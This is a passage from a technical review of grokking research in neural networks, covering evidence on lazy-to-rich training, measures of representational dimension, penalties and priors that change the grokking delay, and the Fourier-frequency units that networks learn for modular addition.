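*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formalises the two stages as a fast approach to the lazy solution, then a slow drift towards the rich one. The evidence is less clear for transformers. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay in a transformer trained on modular addition by raising weight decay from 1 to 5, then restored it by raising α from 0.5 to 1.4. But they normally divide the learning rate by α² to keep early training comparable. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, argue that this correction is wrong for AdamW, the optimiser used for most transformers. AdamW already divides each gradient by its recent size, so multiplying the output by α hardly changes the size of the steps. Dividing the learning rate by α² gives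 networks with a small α larger steps and, in common software, stronger weight decay. Either change shortens the delay.

When Singh and colleagues held the learning rate at 0.001 instead, the effect of α reversed, and networks with a larger output scale generalised sooner. In transformers, α is therefore a poor test of laziness unless the experimenter also controls the size of the steps. This objection does not apply to the results on the quadratic task, because they come from plain gradient descent.

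### Measuring the encoder separately

In a strictly lazy network, the encoder's activations would barely change while the readout did the fitting. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Two Speeds of Learning* with a measure that depends only on the encoder. They grouped the activation vectors into classes by correct answer, projected them onto a random subspace with n dimensions, and tested whether a flat boundary through the origin still separated two of the classes. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest n for which it does so at least half the time. A low value means that the classes are easy to tell apart, because a few random dimensions are often enough to separate them.

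Chou and colleagues illustrate critical dimension with two elliptical clouds of points. Suppose the clouds are centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and each has a horizontal standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, and it classifies 97.7% of points correctly however tall the clouds are. A classifier that uses only each point's position along a line tilted 60° from the horizontal can still get 97.6% right if the vertical standard deviation is 0.1. If it is 5, the clouds overlap much more along the tilted line, and the classifier can get only 59% right. The taller clouds have a higher critical dimension, although the best boundary works equally well for both.

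Unlike effective dimension, critical dimension depends on the classes. In this example, raising the vertical standard deviation from 2.24 to 10 increases the critical dimension but lowers the effective dimension from 2 to 1.1, because most of the variance is then in one direction. Rotating the unit axes changes neither measure. Critical dimension stays the same because it uses random subspaces, which are equally likely to have any orientation. The redundant, sparse and analog codes described earlier would therefore score the same on both measures.

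Chou and colleagues used three tasks in which grokking is well known, and trained both a transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain stack of fully connected layers) on each:

| Task | Possible answers | Training examples, MLP | Training examples, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 113 | 3,164 of 6,328 pairs | 3,797 of 6,328 pairs |
| Combining two reorderings of five objects | 120 | 6,000 of 14,400 pairs | 5,760 of 14,400 pairs |
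| Parity of 3 hidden positions in a string of 40 bits | 2 | 1,200 strings | 1,000 strings |

In the parity task, each bit is +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them, but the network isn't given their positions.

The onset of grokking was defined as the point where test accuracy passed 5% of its final level, or 60% accuracy for parity, where guessing already gives 50%. About 20% to 80% of the fall in critical dimension on training inputs came before the onset, depending on the task and architecture, as did about 5% to 50% of the fall on test inputs. The encoder was therefore already changing before grokking began.

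The test figures are more informative than the training figures, because a fall on test inputs can't come from memorising them. Part of the early fall on training inputs may be memorisation, since an encoder can sort its training inputs by answer without learning any rule, as networks trained on random labels do. At the bottom of the range, though, 95% of the improvement on test inputs came during or after the rise in accuracy, which is close to what a late start would look like. The averages also cover only three runs per setting, and the parity transformer grokked in only one of its three.

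### A bias towards the training examples

Chou and colleagues also argue that the readout adapts to the training examples before the encoder is good enough to support generalisation. Their measure, last-layer alignment, compares the encoder's similarity matrix with an ideal one in which two inputs are similar exactly when they share an answer. They calculate it separately for training and test inputs. When alignment is much higher for the training inputs, gradient updates to the readout improve the training answers more than the test answers.

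In most settings the gap was widest after the network had fitted its training data but before grokking began. It then shrank towards zero as test accuracy rose. Comparable runs without grokking had a much smaller gap throughout.

Chou and colleagues compute this measure from the encoder's activations, without using the readout's weights. Under idealised conditions, it gives the speed at which a new readout, starting from zero, would begin to reduce its loss. A large gap therefore also means that the encoder groups training inputs by answer better than it groups unseen ones. The encoder is partly memorising too, so the split between a generalising encoder and an overfitting readout is less clean than the paper's title suggests. Fitting a new readout tests the old one more directly. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's refitted readout generalised much earlier than the network's own, which shows that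 the readout in their network did lag behind its encoder.

The comparison with runs that did not grok has a further weakness, because those runs differed from the grokking runs in several ways at once. For the MLP on modular addition, Chou and colleagues cut the output scale from 1 to 0.005, raised the share of data used for training from 50% to 60%, and used an effective learning rate 20 times higher. They trained these networks with AdamW, so the objection from Singh and colleagues also applies here. The gap clearly accompanies grokking, but we can't tell from this comparison which of these changes removed it.

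### Opposite changes in two architectures

Chou and colleagues also asked how the classes become easier to separate. The centre of a class is an average of its points, weighted towards those that matter for drawing a boundary. Its axes are the directions in which its points vary around that centre. Centre alignment is high when the centres of different classes lie in similar directions from the origin. Axis alignment is high when different classes vary in parallel directions.

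In all three tasks, centre alignment rose and axis alignment fell in the MLPs during training, and the reverse happened in the transformers. The paper's main text is inconsistent about whether parallel axes help or hurt, but its appendix and simulated examples both indicate that a higher value of either measure makes classes harder to separate. On that reading, the change in axis alignment made classes easier to separate in the MLPs, while the change in centre alignment made them harder to separate. The effects were reversed in the transformers. The classes also became smaller and lower-dimensional in both architectures, which by itself makes them easier to separate.

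Centre alignment depends on where the origin is. Adding a constant to every activation raises cosine similarity without bringing the vectors closer together, so growth in such a constant could account for some of the rise in the MLPs. Unlike the MLPs, the transformers for addition and permutations rescale and centre their activations just before the readout, which may explain part of the contrast even if both architectures solve the task in the same way. Chou and colleagues present these measures as a way to tell apart the algorithms that networks learn. So far the measures have shown that the geometry differs, and identifying an algorithm would require examining the units more closely.

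One exploratory result suggests that the encoder retains information beyond the sum. Chou and colleagues froze encoders trained on addition and fitted a new readout to predict a − b instead of a + b. Late in training, encoders that had grokked did better on held-out pairs than encoders from the other runs, and the MLP did much better than the transformer. Chou and colleagues don't explain this result, but the ring may explain it, because the MLP adds its two number vectors and the length of the resulting vector depends on a − b.

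### Strict and loose readings of the theory

Chou and colleagues tested a strict reading of the lazy-to-rich theory, in which the encoder does not change until test accuracy begins to rise. Their results rule out this reading for the tasks they studied. Kumar and colleagues, however, place the start of feature learning after the network has fitted most of its training data, which can be long before test accuracy rises. Under their theory, one would expect the critical dimension to fall during the plateau. Change counts against their theory only if it occurs earlier, while the network is fitting the training data, and the ranges of 20–80% and 5–50% include change from both periods.

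There is some evidence of such early change. In the MLP trained on permutations, critical dimension was already falling before training accuracy reached 99%. Singh and colleagues found that their transformers' features changed continuously throughout training, even on training inputs alone, and Zheng and colleagues reported in 2024 that the tangent kernel changes well before generalisation. Kumar and colleagues had found that a transformer trained with AdamW soon departs from its linear approximation and still groks. They concluded that the lazy-to-rich transition is "sufficient but not necessary" for delayed generalisation. Since most of Chou and colleagues' networks also used AdamW with strong weight decay, their results fit a limit that Kumar and colleagues had already accepted for their own theory.

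So the idea that grokking always begins with a lazy phase is wrong. A looser version could still be true, in which grokking happens because useful features develop more slowly than the network fits its training data. This is close to what Chou and colleagues propose, and to the competition Liu and colleagues described in 2022 between decoders that learn quickly and number vectors that learn slowly.

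The looser version has to explain why accuracy jumps if the features change gradually. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, give an explanation for networks trained with squared error and weight decay. Weight decay pulls the outputs towards zero, so they fall short of their targets even when every training answer is right. For a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, the fraction of a target pattern still missing is about

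$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda + 2\lambda},$$

where λ is the strength of weight decay (in suitable units) and Λ is the strength of the tangent kernel for that pattern. If Λ is 18 times λ, 10% is missing. If it is 198 times λ, 1% is missing. The patterns that the current features represent worst therefore keep the largest relative error. That error continues to drive the weights, which strengthens the kernel for those patterns and reduces the error in turn.

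All of this can happen smoothly. The network answers an unseen pair correctly only once the correct answer's score exceeds the highest wrong one. If many pairs reach that point at about the same kernel strength, accuracy jumps even though the changes inside the network are gradual. Pracher and colleagues trained an MLP on addition modulo 97 and saw a periodic pattern in its kernel sharpen between updates 3,000 and 20,000. Much of this sharpening happened after training accuracy had levelled off.

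They also trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and weight decay strengths. As predicted, the time until test accuracy began to rise was inversely proportional to the product of the two. They note that linear models with fixed features follow the same law, so this timing does not show that features were changing. The theory also requires the assumption that the remaining error strengthens the kernel in useful directions, and it can't explain the networks that Kumar and colleagues saw grok without weight decay.

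Whether the change looks gradual or sudden also depends on the measure. In *How to Tame Grokking* (2026), the effective dimension of networks learning modular addition stayed high for most of training and fell sharply near the transition, most of all in the deepest hidden layer. Liu and colleagues found that a related measure for their transformer's number vectors rose until the network generalised, then fell steeply. Both results are compatible with a gradual fall in critical dimension. As the two clouds of points showed, effective dimension depends on how the total variance is spread across directions, and the classes can become easier to separate long before a few directions dominate that variance.

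## Whether falling dimension causes generalisation

In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii proposes that the fall in effective dimension helps cause generalisation, and tests the idea by forcing the dimension down during training. In the best case, networks generalised 52 times sooner. But the method changes more than the dimension, and other experiments suggest that which directions a network uses matters more than how many it uses.

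### When the dimension falls

Kazanskii trained a multilayer perceptron with 128 units in each hidden layer on addition modulo 97, using 30% of the pairs. He dated the collapse to the first step at which the deepest hidden layer's effective dimension fell below half its value before training. Individual runs collapsed after about 15,000 to 25,000 steps and grokked after about 250,000 to 500,000. Four of the five runs grokked within the limit of 500,000 steps. On average, those four collapsed at step 19,100 and grokked at step 283,400, so the collapse came 7% of the way to generalisation.

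Yet in Kazanskii's plots the dimension stays high until it collapses sharply near the transition. Smoothing can't explain the mismatch. The plotted curves are moving averages over about 100 steps, which might shift an event by a few hundred steps but not by 264,000. The abrupt changes also appear when Kazanskii plots the last 20,000 steps without smoothing.

The 50% criterion explains more of the discrepancy. It dates only the first time the dimension falls below half its starting value, so it misses any later fall and doesn't require the dimension to stay low. Suppose the dimension starts at 40, falls to 18 by step 20,000, stays there, and drops to 5 near step 280,000. The criterion dates the collapse to step 20,000, while a plot of the whole run shows a long plateau and then a sharp drop. A brief dip below 20 at step 20,000 would get the same date. In both cases the dimension would fall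 twice, and only the first fall would come long before grokking. Even so, a layer that has lost half its dimension can hardly be said to remain high-dimensional, so the two descriptions still don't fully agree.

If the early fall lasts, halving the dimension is not enough for generalisation, because these networks went on failing for another 264,000 steps. Generalisation also doesn't require any particular dimension. A layer that separates all 97 answers perfectly, with one activation vector for each answer, has an effective dimension of 96 if the vectors are equally far apart, as in neural collapse, but only 2 if they are evenly spaced on a ring.

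Critical dimension, which Chou and colleagues use to measure how easily classes can be separated, falls gradually during grokking. Effective dimension can fall abruptly even when the underlying change is gradual, because large variances dominate its formula. Suppose the activations have a variance of 1 in each of 20 directions, while the variance in one more direction grows steadily from 1 to 40. The effective dimension starts at 21, drops to 7.5 by the time the growing variance reaches 10, and ends at 2.2, so most of the fall happens in the first quarter of the growth. Critical dimension would fall only if the growing direction helped to separate the classes. A sharp drop in effective dimension near the transition is therefore weak evidence that the encoder suddenly improved.

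### Forcing the dimension down

Kazanskii's method adds a penalty to the training loss. Let $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots \ge \mu_d$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of a layer with d units, and let $d^*$ be a target number of directions. The penalty is the variance left over after the largest $d^*$ eigenvalues:

$$L_{\text{dim}} = \sum_{j=d^*+1}^{d} \mu_j.$$

The total penalty is the sum over all hidden layers. In the main experiments on addition, it was switched off for the first 2,000 steps and then rose to full strength over 333 steps, which gave the network time to start fitting its training data. The mean time to grok fell from 362,100 steps to about 7,000, with some variation by target:

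| Target number of directions | Mean steps to grok | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 362,100 | 111,000 |
| 2 | 17,000 | 16,300 |
| 4 | 17,600 | 20,500 |
| 8 | 15,200 | 24,300 |
| 16 | 7,000 | 1,500 |
| 32 | 8,000 | 2,700 |
| 48 | 14,500 | 18,100 |
| 64 | 7,000 | 1,300 |

The figures with a penalty come from ten runs each, and those without a penalty come from five runs, one of which failed and is counted as 500,000 steps. Kazanskii concludes that targets from 16 to 64 work well and targets of 8 or fewer work worse. The target of 48 doesn't fit this pattern. Where the standard deviation exceeds the mean, one or two very slow runs probably account for much of the average. In a separate set of five runs, a target of 8 took only 6,700 steps. Small targets may therefore make a slow run more likely without slowing every run.

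The timing of the penalty also mattered. With a target of 16, networks grokked after an average of 21,900 steps if the penalty began at step 500, 7,000 if it began at step 2,000, and 25,500 if it began at step 16,000. Even counted from when the penalty began, grokking took longer with the start at step 16,000 (9,500 steps) than with the start at step 2,000 (5,000 steps). On modular division, however, starting at step 500 or 1,000 gave the best averages, so the best starting point depends on the task.

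Two other results reduce the apparent size of the effect. Kazanskii's comparison runs used weak weight decay, and making it ten times stronger, with no dimension penalty, cut the mean grokking time to 27,200 steps. Weight decay alone could therefore provide a 13-fold speed-up, which leaves a factor of about four for the penalty. The penalty also helped transformers less than perceptrons, cutting their grokking time from 66,400 steps to 33,000 at the standard width of 32. At a width of 128, all five ordinary transformers grokked, but only one of the five with the penalty did. Kazanskii kept the target at 4 directions, which may be too few for the wider network.

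### What else the penalty changes

A network can reduce this penalty without reducing its effective dimension. For example, a layer with eigenvalues of 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 and a target of 2 has a penalty of 1.5 and an effective dimension of 2.56. Removing the two directions with the smallest eigenvalues brings the penalty to zero and the dimension to 1.88. Halving every activation instead cuts the penalty to 0.375 but leaves the dimension at 2.56. Kazanskii's networks normalise the activations in every hidden layer, which limits this shrinkage but doesn't rule it out, because layer normalisation usually includes an adjustable scale.

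A penalty on size alone can also speed up grokking. Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, penalised activation vectors whose length departed from a fixed value:

$$L_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{d}\left(\lVert h \rVert - \sqrt{d}\right)^2.$$

Here h is the activation vector for one input. The formula sets no target for the number of directions. On addition modulo 97 with half the pairs for training, the penalised perceptron grokked after 2,460 epochs, compared with 15,540 for a network with strong weight decay. Its effective rank, a related measure of how many directions a network uses, was 443 out of 512, compared with 402 for the slower network. A third network, with weak weight decay and no penalty, memorised the training pairs but never generalised. Its effective rank was only 135, with one direction much larger than the rest. Among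 these three networks, faster generalisation went with more directions. Effective rank and the participation ratio can differ widely, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

The size of the weights is another possible explanation. Truong and colleagues found that time to grok grows exponentially with the weight norm. When they rescaled the weights just once, the optimiser soon restored the old norm, and the time to grok stayed within about 15% of normal. Only holding the norm in place had a large effect. Kazanskii's dimension penalty also acts at every step. Normalisation weakens the link between the total weight norm and grokking, although in Truong and colleagues' normalised transformer the norm of the readout weights was still nearly constant at the time of grokking. Imposing the dimension penalty while holding the weight norms fixed would help to separate the two explanations.

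Kazanskii's own measurements are also evidence against the idea that dimension sets the delay. When the penalty came on, the effective dimension dropped sharply and then partly recovered, settling at higher values for larger targets. Yet targets of 16 and 64 gave the same mean time to grok. Ordinary runs generalised 264,000 steps after the halving, but runs with the penalty took only 2,000 to 3,000. If the halving itself triggered generalisation, one would expect similar waits. Kazanskii suggests that removing surplus directions matters more than reaching an exact dimension, which fits the results for different targets but does not explain the long wait in ordinary runs.

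### Which inputs the network groups together

Another way to reorganise activations is to add a loss that pulls activation vectors together within chosen groups of training pairs and pushes different groups apart. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, did this with a transformer learning addition modulo 97, keeping group sizes similar in every condition. Within 50,000 epochs, 22 of 30 runs generalised when the pairs in each group had the same sum, 14 of 15 when they had the same difference a − b, and none of 20 when the groups were random.

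So pressure to form tight groups doesn't produce generalisation by itself, and the wrong groups can prevent it. Howe argues that the a − b groups succeeded because sums and differences can both be computed from wave-like features of a and b, so learning one helps to build the parts needed for the other. In a follow-up, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), Howe tested groups based on size, such as all pairs with a in the thirties and b in the forties. These groups follow a simple rule, but wave-like features don't suit it, and only one of 15 runs generalised.

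These results are stronger evidence about what blocks generalisation than about what speeds it up. All ten ordinary runs generalised, so even the correct groups made success less reliable. They made the typical run faster only at the highest of three strengths, by about 25%. The extra loss also made the weights larger. When Howe imposed the same weight norms on ordinary training, none of 15 runs generalised, so the change in norm can't explain why the correct groups worked. But Howe also found that holding the norm at its best value made ordinary training as fast as training with the extra loss.

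Brief, early guidance worked better. When Howe applied the correct groups for only the first 2,000 epochs, all ten runs generalised, typically 2.7 times sooner than without them. Kazanskii's dimension penalty, by contrast, did worse on addition when it began very early. One possible reason is that the penalty preserves the largest directions, which may not be the useful ones early in training.

### Choosing the subspace in advance

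*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) distinguishes how many directions there are from which directions are chosen. The main task was to combine two of the 120 permutations of five objects, so a one-hot input has 120 dimensions. In ordinary training, a network with one hidden layer fitted its training pairs after about 390 steps, but the median run took 64,050 steps to reach 95% accuracy on the held-out pairs.

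One can write each permutation as a 4 × 4 matrix in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. (Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation.) Each of the 16 matrix entries takes one value for every permutation, and so defines a direction in the 120-dimensional input space. Together the 16 directions span what Jeong and colleagues call the target subspace. They calculate the projection onto it from the table of permutations alone:

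$$P = \frac{4}{120}\sum_g \chi(g)\,L_g.$$

Here $\chi(g)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries in the matrix for permutation g, and $L_g$ is the 120 × 120 matrix that sends each permutation x to gx. In modular addition, the equivalent subspace is the plane spanned by the cosine and sine of a single suitable frequency.

Jeong and colleagues then trained networks whose input and output weights had to stay within a given subspace:

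| Subspace | Dimensions | Best held-out accuracy | Median steps to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input space | 120 | 100% | 64,050 |
| Target subspace | 16 | 100% | 150 |
| Random subspace | 16 | 0.8% | never |
| Largest directions of a trained network | 16 | 96.9% | 3,000 |
| Half of the target subspace | 8 | 23.4% | never |

The networks generalised in the target subspace before they had fitted all their training pairs, but they couldn't fit those pairs in a random subspace of the same size. Limiting the dimension alone didn't help either. When Jeong and colleagues limited the embeddings (the vectors that represent the inputs) to 16, 25 or 41 directions but let training determine which ones, no run generalised within 90,000 steps, whereas 16 of 20 ordinary runs did.

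The restricted network has a large advantage, because it receives the entries of matrices whose product gives the answer. Jeong and colleagues accordingly present the restriction as a way to diagnose the delay, and not as a practical training method. They also tested partial help by rotating the initial embeddings towards the target subspace and then leaving training free. If α is the share of the embeddings' squared size that lies in the subspace at the start, the time to grok was about

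$$\tau \approx 447 + 107\,\alpha^{-3.16}.$$

A random start has an α of about 0.13, since the subspace covers 16 of 120 dimensions. The formula was fitted without the ordinary runs, yet it predicts 63,158 steps for them, within 2% of the observed median. Raising α to 0.4 cuts the prediction to about 2,400 steps. Rotating the embeddings by similar amounts towards random 16-dimensional subspaces did not shorten the delay.

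In the fairest causal test, Jeong and colleagues paused 20 ordinary runs at step 5,000, rotated each run's embeddings towards the target subspace, and resumed training. The runs grokked sooner by a median factor of 2.4. Rotating the embeddings by the same angle towards a random subspace gave a factor of only 1.1. A random rotation that concentrated the embeddings in its subspace as much as the targeted one gave 1.13, so most of the speed-up came from the choice of directions rather than the amount of concentration.

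They also denied networks the target subspace, limiting them to one that records only whether a permutation is even or odd. Such a network can work out only whether the combined permutation is even or odd, which leaves 60 equally common answers. It cannot be right on more than one in 60 of all possible pairs, regardless of its depth or training time. All ten networks trained this way got exactly 149 of the 8,640 held-out pairs right, or 1.7%. This ceiling shows that the missing information is essential, but it would hold whatever causes the delay in ordinary training.

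Ordinary runs spent much of the delay relying on the same very simple pattern, the distinction between even and odd permutations, which is not enough to solve the task. Jeong and colleagues split each network's output into a part that follows the structure of the permutations and a remainder. At step 10,000, the even-odd distinction made up 96% of the structured part. When the runs grokked, a median of only 54.5% of the embeddings' squared size lay in the target subspace, so generalisation did not require the other directions to disappear first.

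These experiments apply only to tasks with a known algebraic structure, and they control the embeddings, whereas Kazanskii measured hidden layers. Within those limits, they suggest that the delay depends more on which directions the embeddings use than on how many. A penalty like Kazanskii's could still help if it mostly removes directions used for memorisation.

### Losing generalisation again

A network that has grokked can later lose the ability to generalise. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a perceptron on 1,000 handwritten digits for ten million steps, with enlarged initial weights and no weight decay. Its accuracy on new digits peaked after about a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The drop was much smaller with weight decay. A transformer trained on modular addition also stopped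 generalising when training continued far beyond the usual length.

Prakash and Martin looked for warning signs in the weights by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys any learned arrangement, and checking whether its eigenvalues stayed within the range expected for random numbers. Eigenvalues far outside that range mean that the weights themselves have abnormal values. The digit network had no such eigenvalues at its peak, but its first layer had an average of 7.5 by the end. The strongest pattern in that layer had also changed from a smooth ring to something like a figure 8, which they interpret as memorisation of particular training images.

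They did not track the effective dimension of the activations, so it is unclear whether the loss of generalisation reversed the earlier compression. As accuracy fell, the largest eigenvalues became more dominant in the digit network's weights but less dominant in an embedding layer of the modular addition network.

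## Units that each respond to one frequency

Researchers know most exactly what single units do in networks trained on modular addition. In a network that has learned this task, the weights of most hidden units form a wave over the numbers 0 to P − 1. Each of these units has a frequency k, the number of times its wave repeats over that range. Jeong and colleagues gave their networks the useful directions in advance, but ordinary training on modular addition produces the equivalent directions, the cosine and sine of certain frequencies, and usually aligns them with single units.

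### How a wave computes a sum

Gromov wrote down weights that solve the task for units that square their input. One such unit has the weight cos(2πka/P + φ) for the first number and cos(2πkb/P + ψ) for the second. Here φ and ψ are phases, which shift the waves sideways. Call the two angles A and B. The unit's activation is

$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = 1 + \tfrac12\cos 2A + \tfrac12\cos 2B + \cos(A-B) + \cos(A+B).$$

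Only the last term is useful, because its angle, 2πk(a + b)/P + φ + ψ, depends on a and b only through their sum. The square is essential because multiplying the two waves produces a wave in a + b, which adding them cannot do.

The readout weight from this unit to a candidate answer c is cos C, with C = 2πkc/P + φ + ψ. Multiplying the useful term by this weight gives

$$\cos(A+B)\cos C = \tfrac12\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{P} + \tfrac12\cos(A+B+C).$$

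In the first part the phases cancel, leaving a term that is largest when c is the right answer. Every other product still contains a phase. For example, the angle A + B + C includes 2φ + 2ψ, and 2A − C includes φ − ψ. If the phases vary at random from unit to unit, these other products mostly cancel when summed. With n units, the first part grows in proportion to n, and the other products only in proportion to √n.

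Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, measured how many units this takes. He built networks for addition modulo 97 from cosine weights with random phases, without any training, and tested them:

| Hidden units | Accuracy with squaring units | Accuracy with ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 62% | 13% |
| 64 | 96% | 37% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 75% |
| 256 | 100% | 98% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.99% |

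The cancellation fails in networks that use the same weights for both numbers, so that φ = ψ, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. The angle 2A − C then has no phase left, so the matching term survives the sum over units. This term raises the output for c = 2a, and its partner raises the output for c = 2b, each by half as much as the output for the right answer is raised. The right answer still has the largest output, and larger weights increase its margin. For the pair (3, 4), the output is largest for 7 but is also raised for 6 and 8.

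### Why the network needs several frequencies

Take P = 7 and suppose that every unit has frequency 1. After the leftovers cancel, the score of a candidate c is proportional to cos(2π(a + b − c)/7). The right answer scores 1, but an answer that is off by one scores 0.62. The other two frequencies available at P = 7 have different near misses:

| Frequency | Right answer | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 3 |
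|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All three waves peak at the right answer but take different values from one another at every other answer, so their sum is 3.5 higher at the right answer than at any other. With frequency 1 alone, the right answer is only 0.38 above the next highest.

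The problem gets worse as P grows. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, with P = 113 and frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Their main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, that answer would score about 1.4 in total, against 5 for the right one.

A single unit could carry several frequencies, but squaring a mixture of frequencies k and m also produces waves in ka + mb, which do not depend on the sum a + b alone and only add noise. A network therefore does better when its units divide the frequencies among them. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, restate a supporting theorem by Morwani and colleagues. Among squaring networks with at least 4(P − 1) units, those with the largest possible lead for the right answer (for a given overall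 weight size) have exactly one frequency in every unit and use every frequency in at least one unit.

In a network with one hidden layer, no ReLU unit can respond to all the pairs with one sum and to no others, so the network cannot give each answer its own unit. A unit's input is $u_a + v_b$, with one weight for each number. Among the P pairs with a given sum, every a occurs once and every b occurs once, so the unit's inputs over those pairs add up to the same total whichever sum is chosen. If the input is positive for every pair that sums to 2, that total is positive, and then at least one pair with each other sum must also have a positive input. A unit in such a layer therefore has to respond to something that many answers share, such as a frequency.

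### What trained networks contain

Gromov's trained networks came close to his formula, both with and without weight decay. Their units had periodic weights, and the readout phase was approximately the sum of the two input phases. They reached perfect accuracy with fewer units than the formula needs when its phases are random, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better. Extra width added units with the same frequencies and different phases rather than new features. This makes the code redundant, although the cancellation depends on the phase differences between units that share a frequency.

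Nanda and colleagues approximated the activation of each unit in their transformer, over all input pairs, using products and squares of sines and cosines at one frequency. For 433 of the 512 units, this approximation explained more than 85% of the variance. When they grouped these 433 units by frequency, they found that each group's readout weights contained almost only that group's frequency. For instance, the 44 units with frequency 14 affected the outputs only through a cosine and a sine of frequency 14.

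Replacing the activations of the 433 units with their one-frequency approximations raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse, while removing every frequency except these five reduced it by 70%. The network evidently uses these five frequencies to compute its answers, and the rest of the output is mostly noise.

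Nanda and colleagues also deleted ten directions from the hidden activations, a cosine and a sine direction for each frequency, and the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing. But this test would give the same result if someone rotated the activations, so it cannot show that individual units each respond to one frequency. The evidence for specialisation is the close fit to 433 units, and 79 units did not meet that standard.

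Networks also differ in how many frequencies they use. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that one-layer transformers use three to eight, while one-layer perceptrons use every available frequency.

ReLU units can use much the same solution as units that square their input. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 parts cancel across units with evenly spread phases. He and colleagues confirmed that the network relies on the symmetric part, |x|/2, by training it with ReLU and then swapping in other activation functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² or x⁴ but fell to about 4%, chance level for P = 23, with x or x³, which have no symmetric part.

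In Swaroop's ReLU networks, trained with strong weight decay, the input weights were close to square waves, which jump between one high and one low value, rather than cosines. A square wave of frequency k also contains weaker waves at 3k, 5k and so on. Swaroop measured the wave at 3k at up to 22% of the main wave, and the one at 5k at up to 7%. When he built networks by hand, square input waves worked slightly better than cosines for ReLU units and worse for squaring units, which may be why training produces square waves only with ReLU.

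Tanh networks are an exception to the rule about phases. Almost all of their 256 units had a clear main frequency, and the networks reached 99.6% accuracy, but the readout phase was either the sum of the input phases or half a turn away from it. Tanh has no symmetric part around zero. A unit's bias could introduce one whose sign depends on the sign of the bias, and reversing that sign would shift the phase by half a turn, but Swaroop leaves the question open.

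### The inverse participation ratio

To follow these waves through training, experimenters need a number that says how close a unit is to having one frequency. Gromov used the inverse participation ratio. Write the unit's weights as a sum of waves, and let $\tilde w_\nu$ be the Fourier coefficient (the size and phase of the wave) at frequency ν. Then

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_\nu |\tilde w_\nu|^4}{\left(\sum_\nu |\tilde w_\nu|^2\right)^2}.$$

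A unit's inverse participation ratio (IPR) is one divided by the participation ratio, with the squared coefficients in place of the eigenvalues. If the unit's weights spread equally over D coefficients, its IPR is 1/D.

A unit with one frequency might be expected to score 1. In the usual complex Fourier basis it scores 1/2, because a cosine there consists of two complex waves turning in opposite directions:

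$$\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k a}{P} + \varphi\right) = \tfrac12 e^{i\varphi}e^{2\pi i k a/P} + \tfrac12 e^{-i\varphi}e^{-2\pi i k a/P}.$$

The two coefficients have equal size, so D is 2. An implementation that combines them into one number per frequency gives a score of 1, and *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports that value for its exact solution. If the sine and cosine coefficients are separate entries, the score depends on the phase and ranges from 1/2 to 1. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

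In the complex basis, random weights at P = 97 score about 0.02. A unit with 90% of its squared weight at one frequency and 10% at another scores 0.41. An ideal square wave repeats perfectly but scores only about 1/3, so a moderate score can result from the shape of the wave rather than a mixture of unrelated frequencies.

### How the frequencies grow during the plateau

Nanda and colleagues wanted progress measures, quantities that change steadily while accuracy is flat. They built two from the five frequencies of the finished network. Excluded loss is the training loss with those frequencies removed, and it rose throughout the plateau. Restricted loss is the loss with only those frequencies kept, and it fell once they were good enough to solve the task without the rest of the output.

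These measures divide the run into three periods. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised its training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. During the plateau that followed, restricted loss began to fall. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the weights also became much more concentrated on a few frequencies and their overall size shrank sharply. The useful waves therefore grew during the plateau, and accuracy jumped at the end, while weight decay was removing most of the competing components.

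To use these measures, an experimenter must first train the network to the end to learn which frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues suggest avoiding this by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest value. A more important limit for studying specialisation is that both measures use the network's outputs, so they cannot show whether each frequency is confined to its own units or spread across all of them.

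IPR does measure single units. In one of Gromov's runs, the average IPR rose slowly from the start of training, began to rise faster at about the time of grokking, and went on rising after test accuracy had reached 100%. It levelled off below the value for the exact solution. He and colleagues saw a similar course in networks with P = 23. While those networks were memorising, many frequencies grew within each unit at different speeds. Later the leading frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the others. (Which frequency wins depends on the random starting weights, through a competition that belongs to the theory of how units learn features.)

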